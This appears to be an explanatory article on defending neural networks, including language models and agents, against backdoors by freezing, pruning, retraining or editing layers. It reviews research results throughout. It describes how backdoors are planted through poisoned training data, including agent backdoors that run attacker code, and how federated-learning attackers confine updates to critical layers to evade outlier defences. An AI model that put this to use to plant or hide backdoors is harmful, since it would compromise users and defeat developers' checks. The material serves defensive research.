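# Defending neural networks against backdoors by freezing, pruning, retraining or editing particular layers

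## What a backdoor is and how acting on layers is meant to stop it

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a trained neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the network performs normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built one into a classifier of American traffic signs. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor.

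One family of defences acts on chosen parts of the network rather than on the training data or the inputs. The defender may freeze some layers while training the rest, prune individual units, retrain a few layers, or edit weights directly. These methods rely on the idea that the backdoor depends on some parts of the network more than on others, and that a defender who picks the right parts can stop it.

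### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function:

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_0$ is the input, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and constants of layer $i$, and $a_i$ holds its activations, one for each neuron. A common choice of $\phi$ turns negative numbers into zero, so a neuron can output zero on some inputs and a positive number on others. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations still depend on the input. Many image networks use convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and each filter produces one channel of output.

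Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers in a dataset. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually with much less data. Freezing a layer keeps its weights fixed during training, but the layer still does its computation on every input.

Language models use a design called the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a running vector for each token from layer to layer. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer adds to it twice, as Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, write it:

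$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + W^{\text{attn}}_\ell z^{\text{attn}}_\ell + W^{\text{mlp}}_\ell z^{\text{mlp}}_\ell$$

The first addition comes from the attention block, which brings in information from other tokens. The second comes from the MLP, or feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The $z$ terms are activations inside the two blocks, and the $W$ matrices write them into the stream. Since layers add to the stream rather than replace it, whatever an early layer writes remains available to every later layer unless something in between cancels it.

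### A poisoned classifier in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a network reads handwritten digits, and an attacker wants it to read any digit as a 7 whenever a small bright square appears in the corner of the image. The attacker adds poisoned data to the training set, in the form of images that have the square and are labeled 7. To check the effect, a tester needs 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 images of digits other than 7 with the square added.

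| | Ordinary images read correctly | Images with the square read as 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 990 (99.0%) | 3 (0.3%) |
| After poisoning | 989 (98.9%) | 995 (99.5%) |
| After a defence | 975 (97.5%) | 12 (1.2%) |

The middle column gives clean accuracy, the share of untriggered test inputs that the network handles correctly. The right-hand column gives the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs on which the network does what the attacker wants. The attacker needs a high ASR and unchanged clean accuracy, since an owner would notice a drop in accuracy. The defender needs both numbers too, because a useless network that answers 3 to every input has an ASR of zero.

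Real results are similar to the invented ones. When Gu and colleagues poisoned a digit classifier, its average error on clean images went from 0.50% to 0.48%, and it assigned the attacker's label to more than 99% of triggered images. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) cut the ASR of a backdoored face recogniser from 99% to 0% by removing neurons with low activation on clean faces. Its rule was to stop pruning once clean accuracy had fallen by about 4%.

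A language model's ASR depends a good deal on what counts as a successful attack. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, scored one poisoned chat model in two ways. Its ASR was 54.3% by keyword matching, but 35.0% when they counted only the answers that GPT-4 graded as maximally harmful. It is therefore safest to compare ASRs from the same experiment.

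### Why language models make this pressing

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where an attacker can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents installed a backdoor at every size, though the largest models saw over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. This contradicted the earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would have made large models harder to poison. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. A hundred documents were not enough. The backdoor only made the models switch to gibberish, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise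 in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not establish that 250 documents could install something as complex as data theft in a much larger frontier model.

More harmful behaviour is possible, at least with more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus so that the resulting agent, a model that issues commands on a user's computer, would run code of the attacker's choosing. The backdoor survived a clean version of the later training stages. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. These rates are higher than a single try would give, but a deployed agent does get many attempts. The poisoned models averaged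 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the unpoisoned model, so a test of ordinary ability would not have revealed the backdoor.

### Prevention and repair

A defender's options against a backdoor depend on whether they trust the weights or the training data. In *prevention*, the starting weights are sound but the new training data are suspect, so freezing a layer keeps the data from putting a backdoor in it. In *repair*, the weights already contain the backdoor and the defender has a little clean data, so freezing a layer preserves any part of the backdoor stored there.

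| | Prevention | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Trusted | Backdoored on arrival |
| Data | Attacker supplies some or all of the new training data | Attacker supplied or altered the original data; defender has a small clean set |
| Training run | Defender | Attacker or an unwitting developer ran the original training; defender runs any retraining |
| Choice of trainable layers | Defender | Whoever ran the original training chose first; defender chooses for the retraining |
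| Effect of freezing a layer | New data cannot write a backdoor there | Anything already written there stays |

In the typical setting for prevention, a company fine-tunes its own model on customers' data. *SLDR* (2026) describes an attacker who submits data through an online interface and has no access to weights or gradients, while the provider keeps full access to the model. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that the provider can also deny the attacker parameters by choosing which layers the training run updates. Both works concern fine-tuning that removes a model's refusal of harmful requests, which needs no trigger, but each side has the same powers in a backdoor attack of this kind. The attacker can influence the weights only through the training examples, and those examples can't change frozen layers. Liu and colleagues apply this idea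 in their work on critical layers by freezing the layers that fine-tuning would otherwise change most.

Defenders who repair a trained network start at a disadvantage because the attacker may have controlled its training. Gu and colleagues allow their attacker to add poisoned examples, change the training settings or set weights by hand. The attacker cannot change the network's architecture, which the user specifies, or see the user's private test images. An attacker can also choose which layers carry the backdoor. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), an attacker froze the first six layers of a small language model, trained the rest on poisoned data and still reached an attack success rate of 100%.

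If a defender freezes a layer that carries the backdoor, the backdoor stays. Gu and colleagues tested this with a common shortcut, in which a user downloads the backdoored American sign classifier, freezes its convolutional layers, and retrains the remaining layers from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs. The resulting network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of those with the trigger. A network that started from weights without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. Retraining weakened the attack but did not remove it, as the trigger still lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by about 13 points, compared with 2.5 points for the other network.

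A short argument shows why retraining the later layers may not be enough. Write the network as $g(h(x))$, where $h$ stands for the frozen layers and $g$ for the layers that the defender retrains. Suppose the attacker has arranged $h$ so that an input with the trigger produces the same activations as a genuine example of the target class:

$$h(x_{\text{trigger}}) = h(x_{\text{target}})$$

If $h(x_{\text{trigger}}) = h(x_{\text{target}})$, then $g(h(x_{\text{trigger}})) = g(h(x_{\text{target}}))$ for any $g$. The later layers receive only the output of the frozen ones, so training them on clean data cannot make them distinguish the two inputs. *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2020) builds its attack on this fact. An exact match is an ideal case, and if the match is only approximate, retraining the later layers may still separate the inputs.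 But the attacker may not have to guess which layers the user will freeze, because whoever publishes a model can recommend a set of frozen layers in the accompanying tutorial, as *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) points out.

Language-model users often freeze weights without thinking of it as a security decision. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune with less memory and compute, freezes each original weight matrix and trains a small correction that is added to it, giving $W' = W_{\text{pre}} + s\,\Delta W$, where $s$ scales the correction. Any backdoor in $W_{\text{pre}}$ remains in the sum, so the correction has to outweigh it. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, report that a correction trained on clean data is usually too weak to do this, whereas fine-tuning all the weights, which overwrites the originals, removes more of the backdoor.

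The way a backdoor was planted does not determine which case a defender faces. In Kim and colleagues' setting, the attacker can only contribute training data, but the defender has to repair a finished model without a clean original or access to the data. The developer in Hu and colleagues' experiment also faces a repair after pretraining, with clean data but poisoned weights, and has no reason to suspect it. If that developer froze layers to protect the model from bad fine-tuning data, the frozen layers could preserve the backdoor planted during pretraining.

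Defenders in the repair case also differ in what they know, and a result is less useful to someone who lacks the same knowledge. Kim and colleagues assume that the defender already knows the trigger. Khilar's auditor does not know the trigger but has the clean model that the suspect model came from, plus a few clean fine-tuned versions of that clean model. Luong and Chen give their defender only clean data for the task.

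### The argument in five premises

The case for acting on layers, in prevention or in repair, comes down to five premises:

1. The backdoor depends on identifiable parts of the network.
2. The defender can find those parts.
3. Changing those parts, or keeping them from changing, stops the behaviour.
4. The network's ordinary performance survives.
5. An attacker cannot make the backdoor depend on other parts instead.

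There is good evidence that some backdoors have identifiable parts. In the poisoned digit classifier, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that seemed dedicated to detecting the trigger. In the traffic-sign network they found no such filters, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present. The same people poisoned both networks in the same way, yet these parts were at opposite ends of the two networks, so a fixed rule about where to look is risky.

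A defender repairing a network can look for the parts involved by examining a model that already has the backdoor, while a defender trying to prevent one has to predict from the clean model where it would form.

The part of a model that reveals a backdoor also may not be the part that produces it. Khilar could often read a word of the trigger phrase from changes in a model's early weights. Khilar restored the original values of all the weights the method had read, but the ASR was still 97%, so the backdoor behaviour did not depend on those changes.

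Ordinary performance includes refusing harmful requests as well as clean accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that the activation pattern associated with a backdoor overlapped with the patterns behind a model's refusals, so simply removing the backdoor's pattern also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. A defender who measured only accuracy on everyday tasks could miss this change.

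The other four premises can all be true of the backdoor the defender faces, and an experiment on existing attacks can confirm them, but the fifth is about attacks that someone would design after learning of the defence. Liu and colleagues showed that pruning worked on three existing attacks, then built a new one that evaded pruning by putting the clean and the hidden behaviour on the same neurons.

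Lee and colleagues tested the same premise for freezing, again using harmful fine-tuning instead of a backdoor. They first found the depth at which restoring a damaged model's original activations made it refuse again. They then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples. The attack still reduced refusals to near zero in all six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the depth at which refusals could be restored moved from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28, above the frozen layers. The same freeze preserved that model's refusals when the attack used 10 harmful examples, but failed by 25.

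## What it means to say that a backdoor is in a layer

Lee and colleagues measured the depth in a finished network, but freezing acts on a network that is still training and can learn the new behaviour in other layers. The same problem affects research on backdoors, because people who say that a backdoor "is in" a layer may have measured any of four things.

| Measurement | Question it answers | What it requires |
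|---|---|---|
| Weight change | Where did training alter the weights most? | The suspect model and the clean model it came from |
| Separability | Where do triggered inputs produce different activations from clean ones? | The suspect model and both kinds of input |
| Removal | Which layers does the finished backdoor need? | The suspect model and triggered inputs; layer substitution also needs a clean version of the model |
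| Freezing | Can training install the backdoor without changing this layer? | A clean model, poisoned data and a new training run for each choice of layers |

Removal includes ablation, which deletes a layer's output or replaces it with an average, and layer substitution, which swaps in the same layer from a clean model.

Papers often call layers "critical" but define the word differently, so a layer can be critical in one sense and irrelevant in another. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, 2023) calls a layer critical if the features of triggered and clean inputs differ most there. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for layers whose replacement changes the attack success rate (ASR). Liu and colleagues use it for layers whose activations shift most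 during fine-tuning, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

### One toy backdoor and four answers

The following network is invented, as an illustration. It has a trigger signal $r$, which is 0 on clean inputs. When the trigger is present, each of two early layers adds 1 to $r$. A late layer then adds $5r$ to the score of the attacker's target class, and the attack works if this addition is more than 4. With all three layers in place, the addition is

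$$5r = 5 \times (1 + 1) = 10$$

Removing either early layer alone leaves $r = 1$ and an addition of 5, so the attack still works. Removing both early layers, or only the late layer, reduces the addition to 0 and stops the attack.

| | First early layer | Second early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight learned | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Gap between triggered inputs and real members of the target class, after the layer | 1 | 2 | 0 |
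| ASR with only this layer removed | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ASR with only this layer frozen during training | 100% | 100% | Depends on what the other layers can learn |

The late layer has the largest weight change only because of how the example divides the multiplication between layers. Suppose each early layer added 5 to $r$ and the late layer added $1r$ to the score. The total would still be 10, and removing one early layer would still leave 5. The network would behave as before, but the largest weights would now be in the early layers.

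Separability places the backdoor in the second early layer. This row of the table holds if real members of the target class have $r = 0$ and reach a score of 10 through their ordinary features, and if the late layer passes on only the score. Triggered inputs are then most distinctive just before the late layer and look like other members of the class after it. However, removing the second early layer alone has no effect on the attack.

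Removing layers one at a time makes the late layer look like the only one that matters to the backdoor. The early layers matter too, but when one is removed, the others make up for it, so a defender would see their effect only by removing them together.

The only way to find out whether freezing the late layer would prevent the backdoor is to train with that layer frozen, because the finished network does not show whether another layer could learn to raise the target score instead. If none can, freezing the late layer prevents the backdoor. Otherwise, training may build the same behaviour elsewhere.

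### Weight change

If $W$ is a weight matrix in the suspect model and $W_{\text{ref}}$ is the same matrix in the clean model it came from, the change is $\Delta W = W - W_{\text{ref}}$. Most of this change is usually unrelated to any backdoor, since fine-tuning also teaches the model its ordinary task. Khilar took two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one language model and ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight changes acted on it. The rankings had a correlation of 0.78, so a token could rank high just because of their shared starting model.

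Khilar therefore corrected each token's score by comparing it with its usual range in clean fine-tunes. The corrected score recovered part of the trigger for all three backdoors on which Khilar tried both versions, while the raw score recovered none. But a corrected score can stay high after the backdoor has stopped working. In one case, an attacker's attempt to disguise the weights had destroyed the backdoor, and the method still ranked a piece of the trigger first.

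*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) tested the link between weight change and behaviour in BERT, an early transformer, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. For two attacks, it set to zero every parameter in each of the five bottom layers that had changed by more than that layer's average during backdoor training, then measured ASR and clean accuracy. Large changes were closely tied to the backdoor only in the word embedding layer, which turns each token into its initial vector. The test is fairly blunt, because setting a parameter to zero also erases what it held before the attack. Khilar's experiments could not have detected this link, since their fine-tuning kept the embeddings frozen.

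Khilar also restored original weights rather than deleting them, and the results resemble those from the toy network. In a model with 32 layers, restoring any four neighbouring layers failed to stop the backdoor, but restoring the first eight stopped it. Across three models, Khilar had to restore the first 7, 9 and 15 layers respectively. A search that tried one layer at a time would have found nothing in these models, even though the backdoor depended on their early layers.

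### Separability and layer-wise feature analysis

Several older detectors look for triggered inputs at the end of a network's feature extractor, just before the fully connected layers that produce the classification. Jebreel and colleagues checked whether this was the best place. They took clean images of the attacker's target class $t$ and averaged their activations at each layer $l$ to get a typical pattern, the centroid. They then measured how closely any image $x_j$ matched it:

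$$\hat{a}^l_t = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{i \in X_t} a^l_i \qquad\qquad cs^l_j = \frac{a^l_j \cdot \hat{a}^l_t}{\lVert a^l_j \rVert \, \lVert \hat{a}^l_t \rVert}$$

Here $X_t$ is the set of clean images and $a^l_i$ is the vector of image $i$'s activations at layer $l$. The second quantity is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths, and 0 if they are at right angles.

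They did this for six attacks on two image datasets, with two network designs for each. In the second half of the network, clean images of the target class moved towards the centroid first, while triggered images stayed further away. A little later the trigger took effect, and the triggered images moved towards the centroid too. The gap was therefore widest shortly before the triggered images came to resemble members of the class, which was often before the last layer.

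A backdoor can be detectable at only a few layers. The WaNet attack uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger. In a ten-layer network, the method of Jebreel and colleagues, applied to one layer at a time, caught at most 0.1% of the warped images at any of the first six layers, 68.8% at layer 7, 98.1% at layer 8, 59.8% at layer 9 and none at layer 10.

A defender who has no triggered images cannot measure the gap directly. Jebreel and colleagues instead look for the layer in the second half of the network where clean images make their largest jump towards their own centroid:

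$$l^* = \arg\max_{l > L/2}\left(\overline{cs}^{\,l} - \overline{cs}^{\,l-1}\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and the bar marks an average over clean images. They use this layer and the two before it, and flag an input whose summed similarity falls more than 2.5 standard deviations below the clean average. The widest gap was within those three layers in every combination of attack, dataset and network but one.

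The choice of layer mattered a lot on German traffic signs with a small square as the trigger. The detector caught 1.3% of triggered images using activations from the end of the feature extractor and 99.99% using those from the chosen layers. False alarms on clean images rose only from 4.9% to 6.2%. An older detector that groups activations into clusters also improved with the change of layers, from 0.3% to 96.3%.

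This is good evidence about where to watch for triggered inputs, though an attacker can train a network to reduce the gap. The method filters inputs without changing the weights, and the experiments did not test whether changing layer 8 would lower the attack success rate, so they give no evidence about where to repair the network.

### Removal by layer substitution

Zhuang and colleagues measure the effect on ASR directly. Their procedure has three steps:

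1. Train a clean model until it converges, then train a copy of it further on poisoned data. This gives a clean model and a backdoored model with the same architecture.
2. Replace one layer of the backdoored model with the clean version and measure the ASR. Restore the backdoored layer and repeat with the next one. Rank the layers by how far each replacement lowers the ASR.
3. Start again from the clean model and copy in backdoored layers, beginning with the top of the ranking. Stop when the clean model's ASR reaches a chosen fraction $\tau$ of the backdoored model's.

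For layer $l$, the drop in the second step is

$$\Delta \text{ASR}_l = \text{ASR}_{\text{backdoored}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{backdoored, with clean layer } l}$$

The copied layers form a set $L^*$, and the third step ends when

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{clean, with backdoored layers } L^*} \geq \tau \, \text{ASR}_{\text{backdoored}}$$

Zhuang and colleagues generally set $\tau$ to 0.95 and call the layers in $L^*$ backdoor-critical.

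In the toy network, the second step gives a drop of 100 points for the late layer and 0 for each early layer. The third step copies the late layer first, which has no effect because $r$ is still 0. It then copies one of the early layers, the score rises by 5, and the procedure stops. The procedure therefore selects the late layer and one early layer, and which early layer it selects depends on how the program breaks a tie. The selected set is enough to produce the backdoor, but a layer outside it may have exactly the same function as one inside.

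The results for a real five-layer image classifier were simpler. The ASR fell sharply only when the weights of the first fully connected layer were replaced. Copying those weights alone into the clean model was enough to make the attack work.

A layer learns to work with the outputs of the layers before it. Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, point out that a transplanted layer can fail because it does not fit the layers around it, and that clean accuracy can fall along with the ASR. Part of a drop in ASR may therefore come from this mismatch. Training the backdoored model from the clean one, as Zhuang and colleagues do, keeps the two models similar and should reduce the mismatch. Measuring clean accuracy after each swap would help to detect it.

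The procedure also suits attackers better than defenders, because an attacker has the trigger, the poisoned data and both versions of the model, while a defender repairing a downloaded model often has none of these. A published list of critical layers therefore helps that defender only if the same layers are critical for other models and triggers.

### How the critical layers vary

Zhuang and colleagues repeated the procedure under many conditions, and the lists carried over only in part. They count each weight matrix and each list of added constants as a separate layer, and the constants never turned out to be critical. In ResNet18, a common image network, the type of trigger mattered a great deal:

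| Trigger in ResNet18 | Share of layers that were critical | Final layer critical? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern, such as a square | 9% | Yes |
| Pattern that a second network generates and varies | 41% (17 layers) | Not stated |
| Photo filter over the whole image | 7% (3 layers) | No |

Three trigger patterns of different shapes gave different lists of critical layers, and only the final layer's weights appeared on all three. Moving a trigger around the image did not change the list in the small five-layer classifier. In ResNet18, starting from different initial weights usually gave the same critical layers, but the training settings had some effect. At a low learning rate, where each training step changes the weights only slightly, the number of critical layers rose from 7 after 20 passes through the data to 10 after 50. At a learning rate ten times higher, it stayed at 4 or 5.

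The critical layers also varied with architecture and dataset. In larger image networks, they were mostly convolutional layers, plus one fully connected layer. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that deeper layers tend to be critical because they combine simple features into complex ones. That is plausible for images, although the trigger filters in Gu and colleagues' digit classifier were in its first layer.

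Language models don't follow the same pattern. In BERT and a smaller version of it, the critical weights were in attention blocks near the output and in linear layers in various blocks, but not in the final classification layer. In an LSTM, an older type of network for text, the only critical weights were in the encoder, which turns words into vectors. About half of the weight matrices in the language models were critical, so "a small subset of layers" describes the image networks better than the language models.

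A rule such as "retrain the last layer" would therefore have covered a critical layer for each pattern trigger in ResNet18, but none of the critical layers for the photo filter.

### How attackers use the same measurement

Federated learning lets many parties, called clients, train one shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the clients. They train it on their own data and return new weights, which the server averages. The server never sees the data, so in many defences it looks for clients whose weights are unusually far from everyone else's.

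A defence such as FLAME, which groups similar updates and rejects outliers, can easily detect an attacker who changes the whole model. Zhuang and colleagues tested whether an attacker who changed only the backdoor-critical layers would be harder to detect. They simulated 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and protected the server with FLAME. As a control, some attackers changed the same number of layers, chosen at random from the non-critical ones.

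| Layers the attacker changed | ASR in VGG19 | ASR in ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Critical layers only | 83.9% | 89.9% |
| Same number of non-critical layers | 3.4% | 46.5% |

FLAME accepted fewer than 17% of the updates that changed every layer. It accepted all of those confined to critical layers and 98.5% of those in the control, so the bottom two rows differ mainly in which layers were changed. In VGG19, another image network, whether the attack worked depended on which layers were changed. In ResNet18, layers that were not critical still produced an ASR of 46.5%. If a defender protected only the critical layers of such a network, an attacker could still do fairly well by changing others.

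The attack also kept a high ASR when Zhuang and colleagues randomly removed 60% of the critical layers from the list. This suggests that many of those layers were interchangeable, like the two early layers in the toy network.

A server could respond by looking for outliers in each layer separately. Zhuang and colleagues built a defence of this kind, but their attack still reached an attack success rate of 87.3% in ResNet18 and 94.8% in VGG19 when the clients had similar data. With less similar data, the rates were 52.4% and 64.3%. The malicious weights stood out clearly in the final layer but hardly at all in the critical convolutional layers, so checking those layers for outliers was of little use.

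Foroughi and colleagues followed up this work in February 2026. They found the critical layers by the same substitution procedure, then trained only those layers on poisoned data, with the rest frozen, so that the transplanted layers would work with the layers around them. FLAME accepted 89.5% of the resulting updates to ResNet18, and the ASR in their best run was 97.0%. The attack was weaker in other tests, with an ASR of 66.3% for a small image network under FLAME and 71.5% for VGG19 under a different defence.

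In their comparison with older attacks, they may be comparing a best run with an average, because the ASR of 7.2% they give for an attack that changes every layer is identical to the average that Zhuang and colleagues had reported. They also found that FLAME accepted 57% of updates from the earlier critical-layer attack on ResNet18, while Zhuang and colleagues had reported 93%. Both papers still report that the server accepts far more of an attacker's updates when the changes are confined to a few layers.

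The set of critical layers also changes during training, though slowly. Foroughi and colleagues found that measuring it less often made little difference, because it stayed much the same from round to round. But in an earlier test by Zhuang and colleagues, an attacker who used the first round's set throughout reached an ASR of only 37.9%. A defender who identifies the critical layers early in training could also end up relying on an outdated set.

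### Freezing

Liu and colleagues used a similarity score called centred kernel alignment (CKA) to find the five layers with the largest shifts. Freezing these layers hindered the insertion of a backdoor more than freezing other layers did.

This comparison shows that location mattered, but not that the five layers were specifically connected to backdoors. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on ordinary data, training only its critical layers gave a lower test loss than training only the others. These may be the layers where fine-tuning most easily teaches a model anything. If so, freezing them would also make it harder for the model to learn its legitimate task.

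Khilar's experiments show that freezing and removal can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a backdoor depends on particular layers. Restoring the first eight layers stopped a backdoor that had formed when those layers were free to change, so by the removal test the backdoor depended on them. But when an attacker froze the first thirteen layers and trained the rest, the backdoor still formed. Its ASR was 100% in all eight models, even after the attacker had filled the frozen layers with random noise to disguise them. Later layers carried the backdoor when training could not change the early ones. A defender who found the first backdoor by removal and froze those layers in the next training run would therefore not have prevented a backdoor.

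### Finding a fact and editing it

Research on factual knowledge in language models has a similar problem. A popular approach was to find the layers where a model stores a fact and then edit those layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finding where a fact is stored helps with editing it.

They located facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. A model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers then add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. Finally, they run the noisy version again but restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, those activations carried information about the fact. They express the recovery as a fraction:

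$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If restoring some layer raised the probability to 0.462, for instance, its tracing effect would be 0.5.

To edit facts they used ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix in one MLP block so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

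$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Across 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a stronger tracing effect at a layer did not go with a higher rewrite score when that layer was edited. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing result for each fact.

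ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so it may have worked too well for any pattern to appear. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact rather than replacing it, which is closer to what a defender wants to do with a backdoor. Tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation.

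They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model gathers in others. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing finds the layers that carry the fact now, but an editor only needs a layer that can change the answer, and there may be many.

This result bears most directly on separability and on tracing a trigger through a model's activations. It is less of a problem for layer substitution, which is itself an edit and measures the outcome a defender cares about. But substitution tests only one edit, restoring the clean weights, and a defender without a clean copy has to use another, which may work better in a different layer. Hase and colleagues also studied short factual statements in two models of at most 6 billion parameters, and a backdoor from recent fine-tuning could behave differently from a fact learned in pretraining.

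Later work suggests that the gap varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that write by filling in hidden tokens rather than going from left to right. It compared averages for each layer, which is a looser test than comparing individual facts. In one model, LLaDA, the layers with strong tracing effects were also the best ones to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In the other, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. Two other ways of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so checking tracing against them would not have revealed the mismatch in Dream. The researchers chose where to edit by trying edits across the layers and measuring the results.

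## Where backdoors have been found in language models

A language model with a backdoor has to recognise the trigger, carry that information forward and change its output. Different layers may do each of these. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) used five methods to look for the layers involved, and the results agreed only in part.

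### Five methods on the same kind of backdoor

Lamparth and Reuel began with three-layer toy models, which learned to follow positive words with more positive words and negative words with negative ones. One version also had neutral words. The backdoor made a model switch to negative words after one particular positive word. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, an older language model with 24 layers and 355 million parameters, on passages from books. In 3% of the passages, they had inserted a three-word trigger phrase and replaced a later sentence with an abusive one.

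For GPT-2, the attack success rate (ASR) was the average probability, according to a toxicity classifier, that the model's response to a triggered prompt was toxic. The ASR was only 0.29, compared with 0.03 for prompts without the trigger, so the backdoor was weak. For the toy models, the measure was the share of negative words among the ten most likely next words. After the trigger, this share was 0.35 in the version with two kinds of words and 0.23 in the version with three.

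**Mean ablation** replaces the output of one attention or MLP block with its average over inputs without the trigger. The block's usual contribution stays, but any special response to the trigger disappears. In the toy models, ablating any one of the three MLPs brought the share of negative words down to zero. The results for GPT-2 were less clear-cut:

| Layer | ASR with the attention block ablated | ASR with the MLP ablated |
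|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The zero in the first row is weak evidence of where the backdoor was, because the model could not write coherent text without its first-layer blocks. Among the later layers, the MLPs in layers 2, 3, 4 and 6 mattered most, and no block from layer 9 onwards had a significant effect. Ablating the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together gave an ASR of 0.12, hardly lower than the 0.13 for layer 3 alone, so the rest of the backdoor must have depended on other parts of the network.

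**The logit lens** multiplies activations from inside the network by the model's final output matrix, as if no layers remained, to give a score for each possible next word. In the toy model with three kinds of words, the first MLP's output at the trigger pointed entirely to negative words, and the third MLP's output mostly did. The second MLP's output pointed only to positive words, even though ablating that MLP had stopped the backdoor. The lens finds blocks that push directly towards the final answer, so it can miss a block that prepares input for a later one.

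**Causal patching** was inconclusive. Lamparth and Reuel ran the toy model on a triggered input but replaced one block's activations with those from an input with two ordinary positive words. The share of negative words fell from 0.23 to 0.03 or less for each of the six blocks, including two attention blocks whose ablation had raised the share. They concluded that the substituted activations disrupted the model too much for the method to distinguish between blocks.

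**Replacement** tests whether a much simpler component can do the work of the original. Lamparth and Reuel swapped an MLP for a small linear function:

$$f(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i \,(a_i \cdot h)\, a_i$$

Here $h$ is the vector entering the block, the $a_i$ are the directions in which the block's outputs vary most, and the $\sigma_i$ are adjustable strengths. In the toy model with two kinds of words, replacing the first MLP with a single direction was enough to reproduce the original share of 0.35. This match alone proves little, because $\sigma$ was tuned to produce it. The more informative result is that reducing $\sigma$ to 60% of its tuned value removed the backdoor, while similar changes to a replaced attention block had little effect.

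Replacing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 of a backdoored GPT-2 gave an attack success rate of 0.19 or 0.07, depending on the strengths used. The same replacement in a clean GPT-2 gave only 0.03, or 0.06 when Lamparth and Reuel also altered the embeddings of the trigger words. These two MLPs were therefore only part of the backdoor mechanism.

**Freezing** gave the most surprising result. Lamparth and Reuel repeated the poisoned fine-tuning of GPT-2 with different parts frozen:

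| Frozen during poisoned fine-tuning | ASR |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.29 |
| MLP in layer 2 | 0.14 |
| MLP in layer 13 | 0.14 |
| MLP in layer 16 | 0.12 |
| MLP in layer 22 | 0.12 |
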